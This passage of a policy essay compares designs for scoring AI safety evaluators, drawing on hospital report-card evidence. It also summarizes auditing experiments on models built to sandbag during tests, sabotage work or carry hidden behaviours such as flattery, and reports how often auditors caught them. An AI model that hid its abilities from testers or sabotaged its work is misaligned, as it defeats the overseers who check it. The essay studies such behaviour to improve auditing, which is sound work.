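Risk adjustment corrects a score after an evaluator has chosen its cases. Other designs change which cases count, who chooses them, what the evaluator must state, or who sees the result. The evidence for these designs comes from medicine and from experiments in which researchers audited AI models with known flaws.

### Count every applicant

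An evaluator could be required to publish how many applications it received, how many it declined and why, with separate figures for familiar and novel systems and without naming developers. Readers would then see if it accepted 95 percent of chatbots but only 20 percent of new kinds of agents.

As with Europe's device certifiers, an evaluator's stated reasons for refusing a case could hide that it is avoiding hard ones, and it could discourage developers before they apply. A central website could log each first request and count it as refused if the evaluator doesn't answer within 60 days.

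A stronger version scores the evaluator on every system that applied, including those it refused. Hospitals can be scored this way by counting deaths among everyone admitted with a heart attack, so that a hospital that withholds angioplasty from a dying patient still has the death on its record. Researchers who surveyed cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts called this a promising way to reduce avoidance, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Public reporting of PCI outcomes affects cardiologists' decision-making*. *Public Reporting on the Quality of Care* describes South Korea's public reporting on heart attack care, which began with a pilot project in 2005.

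Hospitals' scores depend heavily on which patients are counted. Nathan, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of Hospitals When Assessing Disease-Based Mortality Compared With Procedural Mortality*, scored 625 American hospitals twice, once on all their heart attack patients and once on only those who had angioplasty. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.53. Of the hospitals in the top third for all heart attack patients, 43 percent fell to the middle or bottom third when only angioplasty patients were counted. Some of this difference is due to chance, and some to care unrelated to angioplasty, such as drugs.

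There was also slight evidence that cardiologists avoided some patients. Hospitals' adjusted death rates were on average 0.49 percentage points higher on the angioplasty measure than on the all-patient measure. For patients in shock or cardiac arrest, they were 0.64 points lower on the angioplasty measure, which would be expected if cardiologists left out the patients most likely to die. But the differences varied widely among hospitals, in both directions.

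Researchers can also count untreated patients directly. Nathan and other colleagues did so in a 2025 study of nearly 179,000 patients at 582 hospitals, which he described in an interview with Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania health policy institute. All the patients had a serious heart attack and a blocked artery that doctors had already seen on a scan, but 3.5 percent, or roughly 6,300, did not have an angioplasty. The researchers estimated that treating them might have prevented more than 350 deaths. Nathan thinks that fear of bad scores contributed, but he acknowledges that some patients may have declined treatment and that the data don't include everything doctors considered.

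An all-applicant score would work for AI only where developers can release a system without approval. A heart attack can kill a patient whom nobody treats, but an AI system that is never released can't cause an incident. In the earlier example of 50 developers, refusing the ten novel systems gains the evaluator nothing if they are released anyway, because their incidents still count. If they are never released, the evaluator's expected rate falls to 1.6 percent of all applicants, below the 2.0 percent it would get on a scorecard that ignored refused systems.

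Where approval is compulsory, a regulator could instead send a random tenth of refused systems to a second evaluator. If the second evaluator approved many of them, the first was probably too cautious, though the second might be too lenient.

An all-applicant score can also be unfair, because it can penalize an evaluator that finds a dangerous flaw and withholds approval if the developer ignores the warning. To avoid this, the scorecard would have to separate systems the evaluator examined and rejected from those it never examined. But evaluators could exploit that distinction by rejecting systems after only a superficial assessment.

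### Give every evaluator the same test

Medical laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends each laboratory the same samples and compares its answers with the known contents. AI evaluators could be tested in the same way on a mix of sound models and what researchers call "model organisms", which are models with deliberately planted flaws. Every evaluator would get the same cases, so none could do better by picking easy ones. The examiner would also know when an evaluator had rejected a sound model, which a record of incidents can't show.

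Such a test needs far fewer cases than an outcome record. By the formula in the previous section, distinguishing an evaluator that finds 90 percent of planted flaws from one that finds 70 percent takes about 59 flawed models per evaluator, compared with 1,100 approvals per evaluator in the earlier example.

Several teams have run exercises of this kind, with very different results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. A second team had to find out which. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two that hid abilities and wrongly flagged the three that didn't. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, fewer than the 2.5 that coin flips would get on average.

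This was a hard test because the first team had given the sound models odd habits to cause false alarms. A scorecard that counted only detected flaws would have given the auditors one out of two in the first round and left out their three false alarms. Taylor and colleagues warn that they could not estimate detection rates because they had too few models and only one team of auditors.

Anthropic's auditors did much better on an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two sound ones. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarizing about 2,100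 test conversations. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and Anthropic supplied both the models and the auditor.

Automated agents can take many more tests than people can. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country. Using ordinary conversation, their agent identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of attempts. With the best extra tool, which generated varied text for the model to continue, it succeeded in 58 percent. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the rate to 22 percent. The agent could make ten guesses per attempt and every model had a flaw, so these figures don't show how often it would accuse a sound model.

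An earlier Anthropic project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an agent a single model with a hidden goal. The agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Another agent in the project detected seven of ten planted behaviors.

These percentages can't be compared, because the flaws, time limits and rules all differed. They do show that an evaluator's score would depend heavily on who designed the test, so every evaluator on a scorecard would have to take the same one. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" like the one Brundage and colleagues propose could run the tests. Under their proposal, it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also propose independent assessments of auditors that the public could read.

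An evaluator that recognized a test could put its best people on it, so the examiner would have to disguise the model with the planted flaw as ordinary work. That is difficult for the most capable models, because they come from a few companies that every evaluator knows. One of those companies would have to submit the flawed model as its own. Evaluators would also learn which flaws examiners tend to plant, and each model would stop being useful as a test once its flaw leaked.

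Scoring evaluators on tests doesn't oblige them to take difficult clients either. It removes the reward for refusing such clients, but an evaluator might still refuse because a real disaster would end up in the news.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

A proficiency test is useful only if finding planted flaws takes the same skills as finding flaws that arise by accident, and there is growing doubt that it does.

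In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines when a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven methods to train each quirk and adjusted the training so that the resulting versions showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity worked well on some versions and poorly on others. The tools often did worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how real flaws arise. They usually did much worse when a model had learned the quirk by imitating another model. The researchers conclude that current test models may be poor substitutes for real ones.

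The agent's success in the AuditBench study also depended on how the behavior had been planted. With its best tool, the agent succeeded 87 percent of the time on one group of models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations. Two equally good evaluators could therefore get very different scores if one received more models of the easier type.

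In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behavior that nobody had planted. For example, a Google model misread a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a model's behavior. Three tools that had helped auditors find planted flaws didn't improve the agent's predictions. This is a reason not to assume that success with planted flaws carries over to real audits. However, predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden flaw, so the tools might still work in a real audit.

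Some test models may not have the flaw they are labeled with. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench. To pass, a model had to show its flaw in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. An evaluator that found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right, but would have been marked wrong under the answer key. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking test models for several kinds of realism, including whether their internal activity and written reasoning look natural.

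For now, planted flaws are better suited to a minimum test of competence than to a ranking. An evaluator that can't spot a model openly sabotaging its users shouldn't certify similar systems, but an evaluator that passes this test may still miss a flaw that developed by accident.

### Score probabilities instead of verdicts

An evaluator could state the probability that a system will cause a serious incident within a year, instead of passing or failing it. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

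Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if an incident happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An evaluator that forecasts a 10 percent risk scores 0.81 if there is an incident and 0.01 if there isn't. If the true risk is 10 percent, its expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Forecasting 5 or 15 percent would raise that to 0.0925. An evaluator can therefore expect its best score when it reports the risk it believes is correct.

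But easy cases still get better raw scores. An honest forecast of 2 percent for an ordinary system has an expected score of 0.02 × 0.9604 + 0.98 × 0.0004 = 0.0196, less than a quarter of the 0.09 for the novel system. An evaluator that wanted a low average would refuse novel systems, just as it would if the scorecard counted incidents.

Comparing each forecast with a reference forecast for the same system avoids penalizing evaluators for taking hard cases. Suppose a public formula puts a novel system's risk at 6 percent, while an evaluator that has examined the system knows the risk is 10 percent.

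| | Score if there is an incident (10%) | Score if there isn't (90%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference says 6% | 0.8836 | 0.0036 | 0.0916 |
| Evaluator says 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| Evaluator's advantage | 0.0736 | −0.0064 | 0.0016 |

The expected advantage of an honest, well-informed forecast is the square of the gap between it and the formula's forecast, here (0.10 − 0.06)² = 0.0016. If the formula already gives the correct 2 percent risk for an ordinary chatbot, the evaluator gains nothing by assessing it. It gains most from systems whose risk the formula gets wrong, which are often the novel ones. An incident even helps an evaluator that forecast a higher risk than the formula did.

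The advantage is tiny compared with the effect of luck. In the nine years out of ten with no incident, the better-informed evaluator scores slightly worse than the reference. It would take about 1,760 forecasts like this one to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the evaluator was better. A larger gap between the evaluator and the reference would take fewer forecasts to detect, but probability scoring does little to solve the problem of small samples.

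Upcoding could also continue if the reference depends on the evaluator's description of the system. An evaluator could exaggerate the danger until the formula gave 20 percent and then forecast 10 percent, which would raise its expected advantage from 0.0016 to 0.01. The reference should therefore come from someone else, perhaps other evaluators who have seen the same evidence.

A client may want a lower forecast than the evaluator believes. Forecasting 2 percent when the risk is 10 percent worsens the evaluator's expected score by 0.0064. An evaluator might accept that penalty to keep a client worth $2 million a year, unless it could lose its license for a poor average score.

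A forecast can also change what happens. If a developer reads that there is a 10 percent chance of an incident and fixes the system, or decides not to release it, the absence of an incident doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Each forecast would have to apply to one version of the system under stated conditions, and many would never be scored because the developer changed the system first.

Planted flaws avoid this problem because the examiner already knows the answers. Treutlein's auditor gave each saboteur more than a 97 percent chance of being one, and each sound model less than a 50 percent chance. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was therefore about 0.10 at worst, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50 percent every time. The score improves with the auditor's confidence about the saboteurs and worsens with its remaining suspicion of the sound models, while a result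 of five out of five reflects neither.

### Take away the choice of cases

If a public body assigns AI systems to evaluators, evaluators can't refuse the hard ones and developers can't choose a lenient evaluator. The Gujarat experiment, which combined random assignment with central pay and re-checks, is good evidence that this combination reduces leniency, but it didn't test whether evaluators avoid hard cases less.

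Random assignment doesn't guarantee an equal share of hard cases. If a fifth of all systems are novel, an evaluator with 50 assignments will get ten novel ones on average, but one evaluator could easily get seven and another 13. With the risks in the earlier example, their expected incident rates would be 3.1 and 4.1 percent, even though their work is equally good. The public body could fix this by drawing novel and ordinary systems separately.

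The draw would also have to be limited to evaluators qualified for the work, since a medical system, for example, should go to an evaluator with medical staff. An evaluator could then avoid a field by letting its qualification lapse. For the most capable models, there might be only two or three qualified evaluators to draw from.

A duty to accept is a milder version of random assignment. Developers still choose their evaluator, but a qualified evaluator can't refuse them. A common fund could pay for start-ups that can't afford an assessment. The duty does less to prevent leniency than random assignment, because developers could still pick the evaluator most likely to approve.

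Under either rule, an evaluator could take the job and do it badly by assigning junior staff or narrowing the scope. The body in charge would have to set the scope itself and recheck some of the work. It would also have to pay more for difficult assessments, because a flat fee encourages evaluators to rush them. But if novel systems earn higher fees, evaluators have a reason to call ordinary systems novel.

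It would be unfair to make evaluators accept a case that could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. They also want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks. A duty to accept hard cases seems to require some protection of this kind, but too much would remove one of evaluators' reasons to be careful.

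### Report in private

An evaluator that receives its results confidentially has less reason to protect them by avoiding hard cases. It can learn from an incident without losing clients, much as heart surgeons in Ontario and northern New England learned from confidential or pooled results.

Michigan has a similar program for angioplasty. Hospitals submit every case and receive detailed quarterly and annual reports, and auditors check records at random, according to *Trends and outcomes of non-primary PCI at sites without cardiac surgery on-site*. The pooled data showed that patients were six times as likely to develop kidney failure if the dye injected to show their arteries exceeded a limit based on their weight and kidney function. Hospitals began to calculate this limit before each procedure, and kidney failure requiring dialysis became significantly less common, as *Reforming Cardiovascular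 Care in the United States towards High-Quality Care* recounts. The complication is so rare that a single hospital would probably never have noticed the pattern.

Michigan's cardiologists treated a larger share of patients in shock than New York's did. This fits the idea that private feedback doesn't cause avoidance, but the two states differ in other ways.

In Japan, feedback without much collaboration had less effect. Saito, Inohara and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking System Monitoring on Quality Improvement in Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, studied a website where 1,194 institutions could compare seven measures of their angioplasty care with the national average. Over three years, 38 percent of the institutions never looked at it. Between 2019 and 2020, institutions that had looked in 2019 increased their use of the safer route through the wrist by 2.3 percentage points, compared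 with 0.7 points at the others. The difference was much smaller the following year. Using the website had no clear effect on how fast institutions treated heart attacks.

The share of urgent heart patients at the institutions that had looked rose from 38.1 to 40.2 percent, but only because planned procedures fell faster than urgent ones in the first year of the pandemic. Based on the published totals, planned procedures fell from about 56,300 to 49,700 and urgent ones from about 34,700 to 33,400, so the higher share doesn't mean the institutions were taking more hard cases. The website also treated a high share of urgent cases as a sign of good care and didn't score deaths, so it gave hospitals no reason to avoid high-risk patients.

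Private feedback can therefore improve care, especially when doctors meet to work out what to change. The evidence that it does so without leading doctors to avoid hard cases is much weaker. A proper test would randomly assign hospitals to private or public reporting and follow all their patients, including those they didn't treat.

AI evaluators could pool their incidents and near misses in the same way. They might be reluctant, because they compete and have promised their clients confidentiality. Private feedback also wouldn't stop an evaluator that knowingly profits from being lenient, and hospitals and insurers would still not know which certificates to trust. A regulator could see the results without publishing them, but evaluators might then avoid hard cases to protect themselves from the regulator.

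### Review what went wrong

Evaluators would have less to fear from bad luck if experts reviewed each incident before it counted against them. Klein wants independent case review to be part of how cardiologists are judged. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI*, a review of 1,163 deaths in one state, cites earlier studies in which most deaths after angioplasty resulted from how ill the patients already were, and reviewers considered few of them preventable. A score based on preventable deaths would give doctors much less reason to turn away a patient who may die whatever they do.

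After an AI incident, reviewers could ask whether a competent evaluator would have found the flaw with the access and time available. They would learn more from one incident than a reader could from a rate on a scorecard. However, they would know the outcome, which makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. It would help to have them also review a sample of approvals that led to no incident, without telling them which were which. Reviewers might also be lenient with colleagues, and evaluators could prepare for reviews by documenting every step at length, whether or not the steps made anyone safer.

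### Score groups or use wide bands

The Netherlands publishes risk-adjusted death rates for hospitals rather than surgeons. *Using real-world data to monitor and improve quality of care* (Timmermans, Houterman and colleagues, 2022) describes the funnel plot it uses, which charts each hospital's result against its expected number of deaths. Lines mark the range in which 95 or 99 percent of average hospitals would fall by chance. The range is wider for small hospitals, so they need a more extreme result to stand out. The chart for bypass surgery combines three years of data. Doctors can see more detail in private. An independent auditor visits every year to compare the data with medical records, which should discourage upcoding.

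It isn't clear whether this has stopped doctors from avoiding high-risk patients. The share of Dutch angioplasty patients in shock was 2.8 percent in 2015 and 2.9 percent in 2019. But the share of bypass patients with a very high predicted risk fell from 4.1 percent in 2013 to 2.5 percent in 2019. Surgeons may have become more cautious, or doctors may have started to treat the sickest patients in other ways. The figures leave out patients who had neither procedure, and they don't include another country for comparison.

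Other report cards use simple bands. *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards* looked at ten German websites, seven of which used symbols such as traffic lights. Bands keep readers from making too much of the difference between tenth and eleventh place, but they also make the boundaries more important. An evaluator in the middle of a band can take a risky case with little chance of dropping to a lower one, but an evaluator near the bottom may refuse it for fear of dropping.

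For AI evaluators, bands wide enough to allow for luck would miss most poor performers. In the earlier example, an average evaluator that approves all 50 systems can expect 1.8 incidents a year. If the scorecard flags only incident counts that such an evaluator would reach less than 2.5 percent of the time, the threshold is six. An evaluator whose approved systems are twice as likely to cause incidents would reach six in only about 14 percent of years. Combining three years of results would raise its chance of being flagged to about half.

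Scoring evaluators as a group reduces the effect of a single incident. One incident adds two percentage points to the raw rate of a single evaluator with 50 approvals, but only 0.4 points to that of a group of five evaluators with 250 approvals in total. However, a group score could hide one evaluator's carelessness, and the others might press that evaluator to turn away risky clients. Many cardiologists said their colleagues had put similar pressure on them.

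Leivaditis and colleagues favor shared accountability for surgical results, along with experts who explain the figures to the public. Such an expert might have pointed out that a Dutch hospital outside the 95 percent lines isn't necessarily worse than the rest, because one in 20 average hospitals would land there by chance.

### How the designs compare

The table shows how each design handles four problems. Most entries are inferences about AI evaluation, because the evidence comes from other fields or from small experiments.

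| Design | Avoidance | Leniency | Upcoding | Small numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish refusals and reasons | Makes it visible | No effect | No effect, and reasons may be false | No effect |
| Score all applicants | Removes the gain if refused systems go into use, but adds to it if they don't | Penalizes false approvals, as any outcome score does | Still possible if the score adjusts for risk | Little help |
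| Test all evaluators on planted flaws | Prevents it in the test, but not with real clients | Exposes poor work unless evaluators recognize the test | Prevents it, because the examiner knows the answers | Helps a lot |
| Compare probabilities with a reference | Rewards hard cases that the evaluator understands | Penalizes forecasts that are too low, but weakly | Still possible if evaluators influence the reference | Little help |
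| Assign cases at random and pay from a common fund | Prevents most of it | Removes dependence on the client | Possible if hard cases pay more | No effect |
| Give feedback in private | Probably reduces it | Doesn't stop deliberate leniency | Less reason to do it | Helps if evaluators pool their data |
| Review each incident | Reduces the fear of bad luck | Can expose careless approvals | Reviewers can check the records | Gets more information from each incident |
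| Score groups or use wide bands | Reduces it, except near a boundary | Can hide lenient evaluators | Less reason to do it, except near a boundary | Fewer false alarms, but more missed problems |
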